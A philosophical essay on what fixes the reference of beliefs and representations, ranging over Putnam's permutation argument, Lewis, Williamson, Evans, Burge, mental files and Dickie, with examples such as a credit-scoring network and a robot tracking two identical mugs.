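McCarthy has a sensible rule for such cases. He judges a set of ascribed beliefs as a whole, by whether they are reasonably consistent, change sensibly as the machine's state changes, explain what it does and are no more numerous than necessary. If several sets do well, the machine has only the beliefs common to all of them. In the cellar, this rule doesn't determine which boiler N is until the first sensor is in place. After that, N is a, but M is still open.

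McCarthy thought Dennett asked for too much. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper came out, he put the thermostat at level 1 of a scale of systems with beliefs. Leaving it out, he said, would be like starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. He also doubted that a system with beliefs must always have goals. In his view, concepts such as belief have a meaning only within approximate theories, and anyone who pushes them further has to improvise. That may be the right attitude to whether the thermostat's state is about the boiler or the wire that leads to it, but it would be a poor answer for Ralph and Ortcutt, where we expect there to be a fact about whom Ralph suspects.

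### A duplicate room

Suppose Dennett's improved thermostat is in Room 12 of a motel, and Room 14 is identical. None of the improvements rules out Room 14 as the room the thermostat's states are about, since the device would work just as well if someone moved it there overnight. The added complexity determines that the device deals with a heated room, rather than a tank or a train, but not which room.

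Dennett accepts this. He discusses Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours only in ways you could never detect. If someone swapped you with your double there, you would not notice. Your beliefs are nevertheless about the boiler in your own cellar because of "your actual embedding in the world", as with the thermostat. Dretske said much the same about the speedometer and the car it is installed in.

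Complexity still helps in two ways. It makes duplicates rarer, since a second boiler is enough to fool a simple thermostat, whereas fooling a person would take something like a second planet. It also reduces the depth problem. A simple thermostat is connected to its boiler only through a wire and a valve, so its state could just as well be about either of those as about the boiler. If the device can also detect the flame and receive reports from the plumber, all these routes lead back to the boiler, while the wire is part of only one.

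"Embedding" is vague, though, because it could mean the device's present location or the source of its information. Suppose the device recorded in March, while in Room 12, that a plumber had repaired its boiler, and was then moved to Room 14, where nobody has ever repaired the boiler. If the device's present location determines what the record is about, the record became false when the device moved. If the source of the information determines it, the record is still true of the boiler in Room 12. We would surely say that a guest carried from Room 12 to Room 14 in his sleep remembers Room 12. The source seems the better choice for stored information, even if location is good enough for a reading the device is taking now.

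### Is a causal constraint just more theory?

Everything so far relies on the sensors. Putnam thought that appealing to causes could not rescue reference, because a causal theory is "just more theory". Suppose the system also stores the sentence "N is the boiler connected to sensor 1". Someone who wants N to be b can reinterpret "connected to" so that it holds between b and the sensor. Likewise, a philosopher who says that "cat" refers to whatever causes our use of "cat" has added another sentence, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with the rest. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incoherence of Metaphysical Realism* summarises it, causation was supposed to anchor language to the world but becomes one more relation that needs interpreting.

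Lewis replies that this misunderstands the constraint. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, and need not make our theory of the constraint true. In the cellar, the sentence about sensor 1 is indeed useless, but the assignment of N to a depends on the wire. Cutting the wire brings back all six assignments even if the sentence stays, while deleting the sentence with the wire in place still leaves only two.

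Lewis also explains why Putnam's reply seems so strong. Whenever somebody describes a constraint on reference, a sceptic can ask how the words of the description got their reference. Answering in the same terms begs the question, and answering in new terms raises it again. The sceptic can always keep asking, but the description may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the very constraint they describe. Lewis thinks Putnam's reply would succeed if we fixed reference entirely by stipulation, since every constraint would then be something we had added to our theory. He concludes that reference depends on more than stipulation.

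Lewis's answer seems right, and it implies that a sensor can do something for a system that no amount of stored text about sensors could.

### Natural properties

Lewis relied on a constraint that he credits to G. H. Merrill, which concerns the things referred to rather than their causal connections to us. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, but a few correspond to real similarities in nature. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it assigns more natural things and classes. Lewis refers to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but considers it a poor candidate for reference. He treats naturalness as a matter of degree. Physics discovers the most natural properties, while cats and pencils are less natural and are connected to those properties by long chains of definitions. The best interpretation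 balances choosing natural referents against making what we say true.

Williams (2007) regards this as the best answer an interpretationist can give. Without an answer of this kind, the permutation argument would reduce interpretationism to absurdity, because there would be no fact about what individual words refer to.

In the cellar case, naturalness has much the same effect as the first sensor. Boiler a really does differ from the other two, because it is burning fuel, whereas the reading on which "on" applies only to b just singles out b. So "on" should apply to a, and N refers to a. But b and c are equally good boilers, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer either as what M refers to. Nor does it help with Rooms 12 and 14. Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain, and suspected that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less natural than rabbits, if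 at all.

### Preferring the interpretation that yields knowledge

Donald Davidson suggested that we interpret people so as to make most of their beliefs true. Timothy Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, proposes that we maximise their knowledge instead, and gives a case where the two approaches differ. Emanuel thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger, and forms a long list of beliefs about her life. They are all false of Celia but, by coincidence, all true of Elsie, of whom he has never heard. If we maximise true belief, Emanuel's "she" refers to Elsie, which is absurd. If we maximise knowledge, "she" refers to Celia, because he knows that Celia is standing in front of him, whereas he knows nothing about Elsie and his beliefs would be true of her only by luck.

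McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, argues that the causal link alone determines whom Emanuel is thinking about. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection, and his only other belief is that she is standing in front of him, which is false. He has no knowledge about either woman, but he is still thinking about Celia. In another of McGlynn's cases, Jane has taken a hallucinogen and sees several figures, of whom only Helen is real. Jane's true beliefs about Helen's freckles and green eyes hardly count as knowledge, since she could just as easily have attended to a hallucination, but they are still about Helen.

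The proposal also has trouble with duplicates. M. G. F. Martin described someone who attends to two identical pink objects at once and thinks "that is pink" about the one on the left. The thought would be knowledge whichever object it was about. Williamson answers that the thinker opens a mental file whose main causal connection is to the left-hand object, and that this connection could provide knowledge of that object even if it never does. McGlynn has found no counterexample to this weaker claim, but doubts that it preserves much of the idea that knowledge determines reference. Williamson's answer again relies on a causal connection to distinguish the two objects.

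Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt the proposal to machines with two changes. They want to maximise the interpreter's knowledge rather than the system's, because we ascribe content to AI systems in order to learn things from them. They also use the principle to choose between theories of what fixes content, and then use the chosen theory to decide between interpretations. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives Lucie a poor credit score, which leads her bank to refuse her a mortgage. Its developers trained it on old cases that people had labelled as high or low risk.

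Suppose SmartCredit often makes very confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. On one theory, its output "high risk" means the simplest property for which SmartCredit reliably does well by the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. Another theory uses the log-loss score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more. If SmartCredit gives a truly risky applicant a 0.001 chance of being risky instead of 0.01, its penalty rises by less than 2 per cent on the Brier score and by 50 per cent on log loss. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the output means "high risk" on the first theory and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" on the second. Which theory gives us more knowledge depends on our circumstances. If speculators are common, fewer of the outputs are false on the second theory. If the bank refuses all speculators anyway, it still has to decide about people like Lucie, and only "high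 risk" is a good reason to turn her down.

This is plausible as an account of how to read an instrument, but odd as an account of belief. The bank could change what SmartCredit believes about Lucie by changing its policy on speculators, even if SmartCredit and Lucie stayed the same. Nobody thinks that what Ralph believes about Ortcutt depends on what the FBI plans to do with the information.

Cappelen and Dever's account of why the output is about Lucie relies more on causation. The name "Lucie" plays hardly any part in SmartCredit's calculations. The system has a large collection of information, so its output might mean only that someone who fits all of it is high risk. If some of the information is wrong, that person may not exist. Following Gareth Evans, they propose instead that we treat the collection as a mental file, which is about the main causal source of the information in it. The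 output is then about Lucie even if everything in the file is false. On this proposal, an output can also fail to be about anyone in particular. Suppose the bank has merged her records with another Lucie's, half from each. Neither woman is the main source, and no interpretation of the output would give the bank knowledge of either. Adding more records in the same proportion would not make the score about one of them.

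## Telling an object apart and recognising it again

SmartCredit cannot tell its two Lucies apart. For Gareth Evans, that alone would raise doubts about whether it could think about either of them, even if nearly all the information in the file came from one woman. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans defended what he called Russell's Principle, which says that to think about a particular thing, you must know which thing it is. He took "knowing which" to mean being able to distinguish the thing from everything else. *Understanding Evans* (Grush 2018) lists three ways of doing this: perceiving the thing and being able to work out where it is, being able to recognise it if it turned up, or knowing some fact that is true of it alone.

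Evans argued against the photograph model, on which causal origin alone determines what a thought is about, as Stampe held it does for the picture of Judy. He agreed that many thoughts about particular things need a causal link to the thing, but denied that the link is enough. He suspected that his opponents had applied a point about names to thoughts. The right causal history may be enough for a word to refer to somebody, but it doesn't follow that everyone who utters the word can think about that person.

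### The steel balls

A man sees a steel ball whirling round. Some time later he sees a different ball, which he could not distinguish from the first. He completely forgets the first sighting, remembers the second, and has no idea there were two balls. He thinks, "That ball was going terrifically fast." On the photograph model he is thinking about the second ball, because his memory comes from it. Evans holds that he is not thinking about either ball, because he doesn't know where the second ball is now, could not pick it out if he saw both, and believes nothing about it that would single it out. It only seems to him that he is thinking about a particular ball.

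The obvious reply is that the man can think of it as the ball he remembers. According to Hilary Putnam's 1983 *London Review of Books* review of *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans answers that this description gives the man a way he might find out which ball it was, but doesn't identify the ball for him. Evans also says, in a parenthesis, that it would not occur to the man to pick out the ball as the source of his memory. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, emphasises this remark. A fact connects the man to just one of the balls, and Evans objects that the man hasn't appreciated it. Sainsbury sees no reason why he should have to, and thinks the example ends up supporting the photograph model.

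Sainsbury seems right about this. Someone who had watched both sightings could tell the man which ball he remembers, just as a bystander could tell Ralph that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt. If the second ball was moving slowly, the man is wrong, however fast the first one was going. There is a lot he doesn't know, but there seems to be a fact about which ball would make his thought true.

Evans offered an explanation of why we are tempted to say this. A visitor tells a receptionist that he would like to register a complaint, and she replies, "Then you want to see Mr X," though the visitor may never have heard of Mr X. She knows what he is trying to do and names the person who would satisfy him. In the same way, Evans says, we know that people with memories aim to think about whatever the memories came from, so we credit the man with a thought about the second ball whether or not he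 can have one. This shows how we could come to say it even if it were false, but it gives no reason to believe that it is false. The two cases also differ in an important way, because the visitor has no information that came from Mr X.

Putnam also objected that Evans's requirement excludes ordinary thoughts. If an eagle shoots past and I can't recall which way I was looking, I can't locate it, so by Evans's requirement I could not have been thinking about that eagle. John McDowell, who edited the book, replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that Putnam had applied Evans's account of objects we are perceiving to one we remember. Putnam answered that a present-tense example would have made the same point.

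Evans may have required less than this suggests. John Campbell described a tomato seen in an angled mirror that appears to be where a second, identical tomato really is. Campbell thought that Evans would have to deny that the viewer can think about the tomato she sees. Grush replies that the viewer only needs to be able to find out where it is. She can move her head, notice the mirror and correct her mistake.

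It is hard to say exactly how much ability is enough. According to Evans, a statue is distinguished from everything else at a given time by being a statue and being in a certain place. To think of it in some other way, you need to know what it would be for the thing you have in mind to be the statue in that place, but you don't need to know that it is there. Sainsbury considers someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. This person surely knows what it would be for Feynman to be the man standing in front of him. If that is enough, Russell's Principle rules out hardly anybody, and the man who remembers a steel ball seems to pass too. If it isn't, we need to know what is missing, but Evans admitted that he could not give a general account of knowing what it would be for something to be true.

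Some philosophers have tried to keep part of the principle. Gersel, in *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects*, argues that Evans meant it to guarantee that a thinker's abilities are complex enough for thought about an objective world, not to explain what fixes the object of a thought. Openshaw proposes that a thinker has a singular thought by maintaining a representation that "locks on" to an object, through links that let the thinker reliably form true beliefs about it. He develops this partly in response to Imogen Dickie, who connects what a belief is about with its justification. On a view like Openshaw's, the thinker's abilities still matter, but they do not have to distinguish the object from every possible double.

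### Meeting the same thing again

Evans took over much of this from P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959). As Cussins explains in *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, Strawson began with the fact that we never see the whole of space at once, can't watch any part of it without a break, and keep moving about. So to think of things as lasting, we must be able to make sense of meeting the same one again.

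Strawson describes a picture of several identical triangles inside a border. Anyone looking at it sees everything at once and can specify a triangle by its position relative to the border. He contrasts this with our own situation, where there is no such border. We distinguish two identical cups by where they are, but we pick out places by the things in them, such as the shelf by the window. Cussins stresses that neither ability can come first in the explanation.

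A creature might recognise a thing, in the sense of treating it as the same one after losing sight of it, without being able to represent any principle. On Burge's reading, Strawson also requires a thinker to be able to represent general principles for counting a body as the same one over time.

### Burge on constancy

Tyler Burge thinks philosophers have confused telling an object apart with recognising it again. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he accuses Strawson, Evans, Quine and Davidson of requiring far too much of anyone who is to represent an object. Quine's slogan was "no entity without identity", and he thought picking out objects depended on mastering plurals, pronouns and a word for "same". Davidson required a concept of objectivity, which he thought required beliefs about beliefs. If they were right, neither a baby nor a dog could represent a toy in front of it. Burge replies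 that psychologists have excellent evidence that many animals and infants perceive particular things, and that perception does not depend on language or general principles.

Burge distinguishes perception from mere registration by constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or feature as the same while the signals it causes vary. If you walk round a square table, the image on your retina keeps changing, but you see one table with one shape. Each image could have come from a table of some other shape. The visual system arrives at a likely cause through automatic processes that the perceiver neither carries out nor knows about. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts Burge's point, the visual system no more represents its own principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws.

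Frogs have size constancy. Early researchers thought that frogs snap at flies almost solely because of certain cells in the retina that respond to small dark moving spots. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* describes later experiments in which frogs usually ignored a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object caused it, but snapped at a small object so close that its spot was large. The frog's response therefore follows the size of the object better than the size of the image, which is some reason to say that its state is about the object. There is the same reason to say that a robot's state is about a cup if that state stays the same while the cup's image changes.

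Constancy doesn't determine which fly a frog perceives, however. Suppose a frog is looking at a fly called Fred, and somebody secretly replaces Fred with an exact double. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, asks whether the content of the frog's perception changes, or whether the frog represented only that some fly was passing. Burge holds that every perception has an element that singles out a particular thing. Schwarz objects that Burge stipulates this instead of arguing for it, and that a systematic psychology of frogs might do better without it. Burge also explains which thing a perception is of causally, since he requires an accurate perception to be caused by its object. So constancy helps with the depth problem, but causation has to distinguish Fred from his double. Dretske makes much the same division with his speedometer example.

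Adams and Maher deny that constancy is sufficient even for representation. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature, and an animal may shiver when its temperature hasn't dropped. Burge counts responses like this as mere registration. He distinguishes constancy mechanisms from them because constancy mechanisms respond to something further away, but Adams and Maher don't see why distance should matter. They also don't think it can matter that the signals in between vary. The outline of a sphere is the same from every side, but nobody would conclude that we can perceive cubes and not spheres. They concede that this example is not decisive, and they are right, because the image of a ball still grows as the ball approaches and changes as the light does.

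Adams and Maher also object that constancy is imperfect in predictable ways. Our estimates of an object's size tend to be pulled towards the size of its image, and the mechanism cannot correct itself when this happens. They conclude that its errors count as errors only by somebody else's standard, unless it belongs to a larger system that can respond to them.

Other critics doubt that constancy is necessary. Schwarz points out that a person's sense of temperature can mislead them about an object, yet Burge sees no need to assign accuracy conditions to feelings of heat. Burge also treats smell as largely a matter of registration. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that salmon learn the chemical character of their home stream before or during their journey to the sea, remember it while they are in the ocean, and pick it out again from constantly changing mixtures, which looks a good deal like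 constancy.

Burge may also have misjudged his opponents. Davidson, for example, described the shared reactions that give thoughts their content as coming before language. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, notes that Evans's requirements were for thought about particular things, and that he never denied that a creature could perceive something without meeting those requirements. She finds Burge's own account of how we get from perception to thought sketchy. Burge compares the content of a perception to a map drawn from where the perceiver stands, and it is not obvious how content of this kind can become a premise in an inference.

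This objection seems fair, and it limits what we can conclude about belief from Burge's argument. If he is right, a baby can perceive a particular toy without being able to say what would make it the same toy tomorrow. But he hasn't shown that the baby has a belief about the toy when the toy is out of sight.

Psychologists use the term "object file" for a temporary record that the visual system keeps of one thing as it moves. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati, 2016) describes an experiment in which people saw letters in boxes, then the letters vanished and the boxes moved. People named a letter faster if it reappeared in the same box, and the box's location could not explain this.

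These records depend much more on where things go than on what they look like. If a yellow ball disappears behind a screen and a red cup comes out on the other side at the right moment, viewers see one object that has changed. Infants seem to track objects in a similar way. When ten-month-olds see a red ball appear from one side of a screen and then a blue ball from the other, they expect only one object behind it, although they can notice the difference in colour. They can keep track of an object while it is out of sight, at an age when nobody thinks they could state a principle of identity. But they also miscount the objects, which an adult who relied on looks would count correctly.

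### Mental files

Beliefs about an object need to last longer than a ball takes to pass behind a screen. Strawson suggested in 1974 that we picture a person as a machine that keeps a card for each thing it knows about. When the machine learns that Caesar was bald, it adds an entry to the Caesar card. When it learns that Caesar loved Brutus, it writes on both men's cards. If it learns that two cards concern the same man, it copies everything onto a new card with both names and throws the old ones away. Ralph would do this if he found out that the man in the brown hat was Ortcutt. He would end up with fewer cards, although he had learned something. If Ralph instead finds that he has been treating two people as one, he must start a second card and decide which entries belong on it.

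John Perry used a similar comparison to explain how a belief lasts. As Goodman (2024) recounts in *Mental Files*, Perry imagines writing facts about his students on cards on the first day of class. One card describes the woman in the first seat to his left, who has blonde hair, was born in Ottumwa and is wearing a red sweater. Later he erases her seat and changes the sweater entry to say that she once wore a red sweater. At the next class he uses the remaining facts to recognise her. Almost everything on the card may change while it remains her card. Perry thinks a person goes on believing something about her as long as a causal path in the mind connects the later entries to the earlier ones.

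Files also explain how we combine beliefs. Suppose I believe that a certain woman studies psychology and that a certain woman plays the cello. I can conclude that some psychology student plays the cello only if I take them to be the same woman. A third belief, that this woman is that woman, isn't enough by itself, since I must also take the women in the third belief to be the women in the first two. At some point a mind has to treat two beliefs as being about one thing without a further belief that they are, and it can do this by keeping them in one file.

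A filing mistake can therefore lead to false conclusions. Suppose that Judy and her twin Trudy secretly take turns in Perry's class, and he keeps one card for both. Judy studies psychology and Trudy plays the cello. Every entry is true of the twin it came from, but he will conclude that one of his psychology students plays the cello, which may be true of nobody. If the entries came equally from both twins, the card is like SmartCredit's merged file. When Perry discovers the trick, he can divide the entries correctly only if he knows their dates or sources.

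Some delusions look like errors in managing mental files. People with Capgras syndrome believe that somebody they know well is a different person who looks the same. People with Fregoli syndrome believe that somebody who looks nothing like a person they know is that person. Sam Wilkinson, whose work Murez and Recanati introduce, suggests that Capgras patients open too many files and Fregoli patients too few. Either mistake would be hard to explain if a file were only a description of a person's looks.

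Some philosophers doubt that files explain any of this. The belief that Judy studies psychology is supposed to contain a concept of Judy. But if that concept is a file and the belief is an entry in it, the concept also contains the belief. It is also unclear whether the belief that Caesar loved Brutus goes in Caesar's file, Brutus's file or both. Goodman and Aidan Gray conclude that there is mental filing but no mental files. On their view, minds sort representations by whether they concern the same thing, and we don't need to suppose that anything contains them. Strawson himself offered a second picture in which nothing is inside anything else. It is a sort of railway map, with a dot for each known object and lines for its properties and relations.

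In *Mental Filing Systems*, Clarke (2022) replies that something must cause people to combine beliefs as they do. He takes a file to be whatever structure does this, however the brain realises it. This avoids the problem about containment, because a file of this kind isn't a concept. It also makes files rather thin, since Clarke says that the entries apply to one particular object but that which object it is makes no difference to the file.

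The card explains why Perry treats his information as being about one student, but not why that student is Judy. To explain that, François Recanati appeals to the relations through which the file gets its information, much as Cappelen and Dever did with Lucie's file, and this brings back the causal link. So a database can have good files even when it is unclear what they are about.

### Two mugs on a shelf

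A robot has two records, MUG-1 and MUG-2, for two mugs that look exactly alike. When it last looked, the first mug was at the left end of a shelf, at 0 cm, and the second was at 30 cm. People have been in the kitchen since then. Suppose that each mug's current position follows a bell curve centred on its old position, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot now sees one mug, at 12 cm. Apart from the position, it has no reason to expect one mug rather than the other.

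If this is the first mug, it has moved 12 cm. If it is the second, it has moved 18 cm. With a standard deviation of s, the chance that it is the first is:

e^(−12²/2s²) / (e^(−12²/2s²) + e^(−18²/2s²))

For s = 10 this is 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.198), or about 71 per cent. If the kitchen is busier and s is 100, the result is 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.984), or about 50 per cent, and the old positions are practically useless.

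Engineers who build tracking systems call this the data association problem: the program has to decide which stored record a new measurement belongs to. Roboticists use "anchoring" for the wider task of keeping a symbol such as MUG-1 tied to the sensor data that come from one object. (A language model has a related task, known as binding, when a text mentions several people and the model has to attach each property to the right one.)

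The robot is uncertain which record to update. A causal theorist will say that there is no similar uncertainty about which mug the robot is seeing, since light from only one mug is reaching the camera. On this view, "That mug is at 12 cm" is about the mug the robot is seeing, whether the chance that it is the first mug is 71 per cent or 50.

More evidence can help the robot identify a mug without changing how that mug looks. Suppose the robot turns its camera and finds the other mug at 40 cm. Either the mugs have moved 12 cm and 10 cm, or they have changed places and moved 40 cm and 18 cm. If the mugs' movements have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chance that the mug at 12 cm is the first one rises from 71 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. If the standard deviation is 100 cm, the chance rises only slightly, to about 52 per cent.

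Suppose the robot has seen only the mug at 12 cm, takes the 71 per cent chance, and is wrong. It notices a chip in the mug and enters the chip and the new position under MUG-1, though this is the second mug. MUG-1 now contains information from both mugs, as Perry's card contained information from both twins. If asked for the chipped mug, the robot may still bring the right one, because the new entries came from that mug, but if asked for the mug that was at the left end of the shelf, it will bring the wrong one. A program might avoid this by keeping both possibilities open until the robot has seen more, or by opening a third record and merging it later.

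Evans's requirement applies more to the records than to what the robot is seeing. As long as the robot stores where and when it saw each mug, MUG-1 contains a fact that is true of only one mug, namely that it was at 0 cm at that time. The robot can have this fact even if it would never recognise the mug again. If the program deletes old positions to save space, the two records may end up with the same contents, and the robot is then roughly in the situation of the man with the steel balls. On a causal view, each record would still be about the mug it came from, but the robot could no longer treat the two mugs differently, and nobody could tell from the entries alone which record was about which mug.

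Stored positions help only if the robot can identify the same place again. The robot measures positions from the left end of the shelf, but somebody may have moved the shelf or replaced it with one just like it. The robot therefore has to recognise the shelf before it can use a stored position to recognise a mug.

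## Whether a belief must be open to reasons and inference

When the robot with two mugs enters "chipped" under MUG-1, a camera reading causes the entry but is a rather weak reason for it, since the robot could easily have picked the wrong record. Some philosophers think that reasons and inferences of this sort are part of what makes a state a belief about one particular thing. Imogen Dickie gives them the largest role, arguing in *Fixing Reference* (2015) that the way a thinker justifies a group of beliefs settles which object those beliefs are about.

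### Dickie's principle

Dickie (2020), in *A Lemma from Nowhere*, imagines an astronomer writing a report from the data of a telescope trained on one object in the night sky. The report may be wrong, because the telescope may have a hidden fault. But it will match the object unless something unlucky happens. Dickie thinks that beliefs can be in focus on an object in the same way:

A body of beliefs is about an object if and only if the thinker's way of justifying those beliefs converges on that object. The thinker would then be unlucky if the beliefs did not match the object, and it would not be mere luck if they did.

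The condition about bad luck allows for mistakes, and the one about good luck excludes objects that the beliefs fit only by chance, as Emanuel's beliefs about Celia fit Elsie.

A "body" of beliefs is a group that the thinker treats as concerning one thing, much like a mental file. Each body has its own way of justifying beliefs, which overrides other ways when they conflict. For example, if you can see in good light that a cup is blue, you don't change your mind because somebody tells you it is green. Grounds "eliminate" a situation if you could not have had those grounds in that situation, and a situation is "rationally relevant" if you would be irrational not to rule it out. In the official version, a body of beliefs is about an object o if, for any property F, grounds of the overriding kind that make it rational to believe "a is F" eliminate every rationally relevant situation in which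 o is not F.

In *Does singular thought have an epistemic essence?*, Openshaw shows how this allows for error. Sally looks at a red sphere in a distorting mirror and takes it for a thin grey statue. She had no reason to suspect a mirror, so her actual situation is not one she had to rule out. Her thoughts are still about the sphere, even though she is wrong about its shape and colour.

Dickie derives the principle from two others that few people would deny. Suppose you are looking at an orange on a table.

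1. Your "that" beliefs are about the orange.
2. A belief about an object is true if and only if the object is as the belief represents it. So "that is round" is true if and only if the orange is round.
3. Justification tends to lead to truth, so you would be unlucky if a justified belief were false.
4. Therefore, if your belief "that is round" is justified, you would be unlucky if the orange were not round.

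This shows that beliefs about an object must converge on it. For the converse, suppose that your grounds converge on the orange but your beliefs are not about it. They can't be about anything else, since by the first half of the argument your grounds would have to converge on that other thing. So they are about nothing. Dickie argues that this would be a failure, because part of the aim of forming beliefs is to have particular things to think about. A competent thinker fails only through bad luck, and there is none here. Your eyes are detecting roundness normally, and you would be justified in believing that something is round. It would be odd if you needed better grounds for "something is round" than for "that is round". So the beliefs must be about the orange.

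The claim about our aims rests partly on cases where we fail to achieve them. In the 1970s the BBC credited last-minute changes by many different people to "David Agnew", a name it had made up. A viewer might come to believe that Agnew preferred comedy. After learning that Agnew didn't exist, the viewer would give up all their beliefs about him, even if those beliefs contained useful information about how the BBC wrote comedies.

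### Perception, testimony and a forged bard

The principle is meant to explain why several different relations let us think about things. Seeing an orange lets us think about it because beliefs formed by looking at ordinary objects tend to match them. Testimony works because it passes the speaker's focus on an object to the hearer. If a well-informed speaker tells you that Aneurin Bevan was a Labour politician who helped found the National Health Service, the beliefs you form will match Bevan unless something unlucky happens, such as the speaker lying convincingly.

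Some descriptions also let people have beliefs about a particular object. In *Descriptive names*, Dickie discusses "Tremulous Hand", a name for the unknown writer of about 50,000 thirteenth-century notes in manuscripts. The shaky, left-leaning handwriting is strong evidence that one person wrote them all. Scholars who draw careful conclusions from the notes would be unlucky to be wrong about that person, so they have beliefs about him or her. Kaplan's shortest spy is a less clear case. If Ralph calls the spy "Shorty" and believes only what follows from the description, Ralph too could hardly go wrong, so the principle seems to let him think about a man he has no information about.

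A causal link without convergence is easier to find. For more than a century, scholars used "Geraint the Blue Bard" for the unknown author of some songs in medieval Welsh. They placed him in the ninth century and argued over whether he was an apothecary, a minor aristocrat or a priest. In 1956 it emerged that Edward Williams, a nineteenth-century forger, had written the songs. He therefore fits the description that introduced the name, and he is the main cause of everything in the scholars' files. But they worked by matching clues in the songs to medieval history, and only a remarkable coincidence would have given them true beliefs about Williams's life. Dickie concludes that their beliefs were about nobody.

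The scholars' method would also have led them to believe that Geraint was good at Welsh verse, which was true of Williams, and not by luck. The principle therefore has to cover the whole range of properties that the method is used to find out about. It also conflicts in this case with the proposal that a file is about its main causal source, which Cappelen and Dever used for Lucie's credit score. Under that proposal, the Geraint file contains many false beliefs about Williams. Dickie's answer seems closer to how the scholars would have reacted, since they would have said that Geraint didn't exist, not that he turned out to be Williams.

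### Whether the explanation is circular

Ninan (2016), in *Aboutness and Justification*, objects that Dickie's explanation of what a belief is about in terms of how it is justified is circular. On Dickie's account, your belief that an orange is round is about that orange partly because good grounds for the belief must rule out situations in which the orange isn't round. Presumably, they must rule out those situations, rather than ones in which some other thing isn't round, because the belief is true only if the orange is round. But that is so because the belief is about the orange.

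In *A virtuous circle*, Dickie replies that she isn't defining any of the three notions in terms of another. She treats leading to truth as a test that something must pass to count as justification, not as the definition of justification. The candidates for this test come from what motivates a thinker.

Dickie (2017), in *The mind needs to think about things outside itself*, explains this with Robin Hood. Robin Hood's intention to hit a target gives him a reason for what he does with his bow, which justifies his actions in a weak sense. He is also a skilled archer, so his actions reliably lead to a hit, which justifies them in a stronger sense. Dickie thinks that the mind similarly needs things to think about, and that this need guides us when we form beliefs about what we see. Unlike an intention, a need doesn't require concepts. A dog can need company without having the concept of loneliness.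 So the beliefs we form by looking at an orange are weakly justified, and they do in fact usually match the orange. By the principle, they are about the orange.

In *‘This’*, Dickie herself points out an obvious gap in this argument, which is that a reason to do something is not a reason to think that something is true. She answers by supposing that the weak kind of justification counts and seeing what follows. Your beliefs then turn out to be about the orange. Since they usually match it, they are usually true, so this kind of justification passes the test.

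Ninan, responding to the book's version of this argument, is not persuaded that matching an object amounts to getting it right. If I paint an imaginary dog and it happens to look just like Rover, whom I have never met, I have not got Rover's looks right. The comparison is a little unfair, because the painting matches Rover by coincidence, whereas your beliefs match the orange because you are looking at it. But this defence relies on the causal link, and Ninan remarks that a causal theory avoids the circle from the start.

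Pepp, in *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?*, thinks that we can avoid the circle by asking whether your grounds would be good enough if the beliefs were about the orange, and whether they would then rule out the situations that matter. We can answer this without assuming that the beliefs are about the orange. Pepp objects instead that the argument shows that beliefs formed by looking at an object are always about it, without showing what makes them so. Someone who thinks that you pick out the orange by a description, such as "the thing I am seeing", could accept every step. On this view, Dickie has given a general argument that there are no counterexamples, which saves philosophers from dealing with them one at a time.

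Pepp seems right about this, but a reliable test for which object a belief is about would be valuable even if causation explains why the test works.

### How much a thinker has to need

In the book, Dickie compares the mind's need for things to think about to hunger. Heck, in *Cognitive Hunger*, suspects that most people who have ever lived had too little leisure to feel such a need. It would also be strange to explain the thoughts of apes in this way. Heck agrees that intelligent creatures need to represent their surroundings, but thinks that this need comes from other needs, such as those for food and shelter. For example, an animal that leaves its young to find food has to know the way back. In the 2020 paper, Dickie allows that we might seek things to think about only as a means to something else.

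Jones (2017), in *Review of Imogen Dickie, Fixing Reference*, finds a different problem. If all we need is to represent external things, then looking at an orange and believing "that is blue" satisfies the need as well as believing "that is orange". Both are beliefs about the orange, but only the second is justified. Jones suggests that we need to represent things accurately, which would also help us get what we want.

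Openshaw doubts that a thinker has to be rational to have a belief about a particular object. In his example, researchers tell Halle, who has every reason to trust them, that she will wake up connected to a machine that makes her hallucinate. They never connect her, and when she wakes there is a small elephant in the room. Halle ought to suspend judgement, but she is stubborn and thinks "that is moving". Her belief is irrational, yet it is surely about the elephant. Openshaw proposes requiring only that perception give her grounds that would be good enough if nothing else counted against them. He points out that the account then depends mostly on how good her source of information is, and much less on rationality than it seemed to.

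### Evans's generality constraint

Dickie's principle assumes that the thinker has beliefs with the structure "a is F". Gareth Evans proposed that having such beliefs requires meeting the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, if you can think that John is happy and that Harry is tall, you can think that Harry is happy. Evans's reason was that thinking that John is happy uses two abilities, one for thinking of John and one for thinking of somebody as happy, and each can be used without the other.

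Suppose a control panel has a light that comes on when boiler a is hot and another that comes on when boiler b leaks. Nothing on the panel can indicate a leak in boiler a. We could add lights for the two missing combinations, but each light would still work separately. With 100 boilers and 50 properties, the panel would need 5,000 lights, whereas a system with one component for each boiler and one for each property would need 150 components. The lights would also fail separately, whereas someone who forgets who John is loses every thought about John at once.

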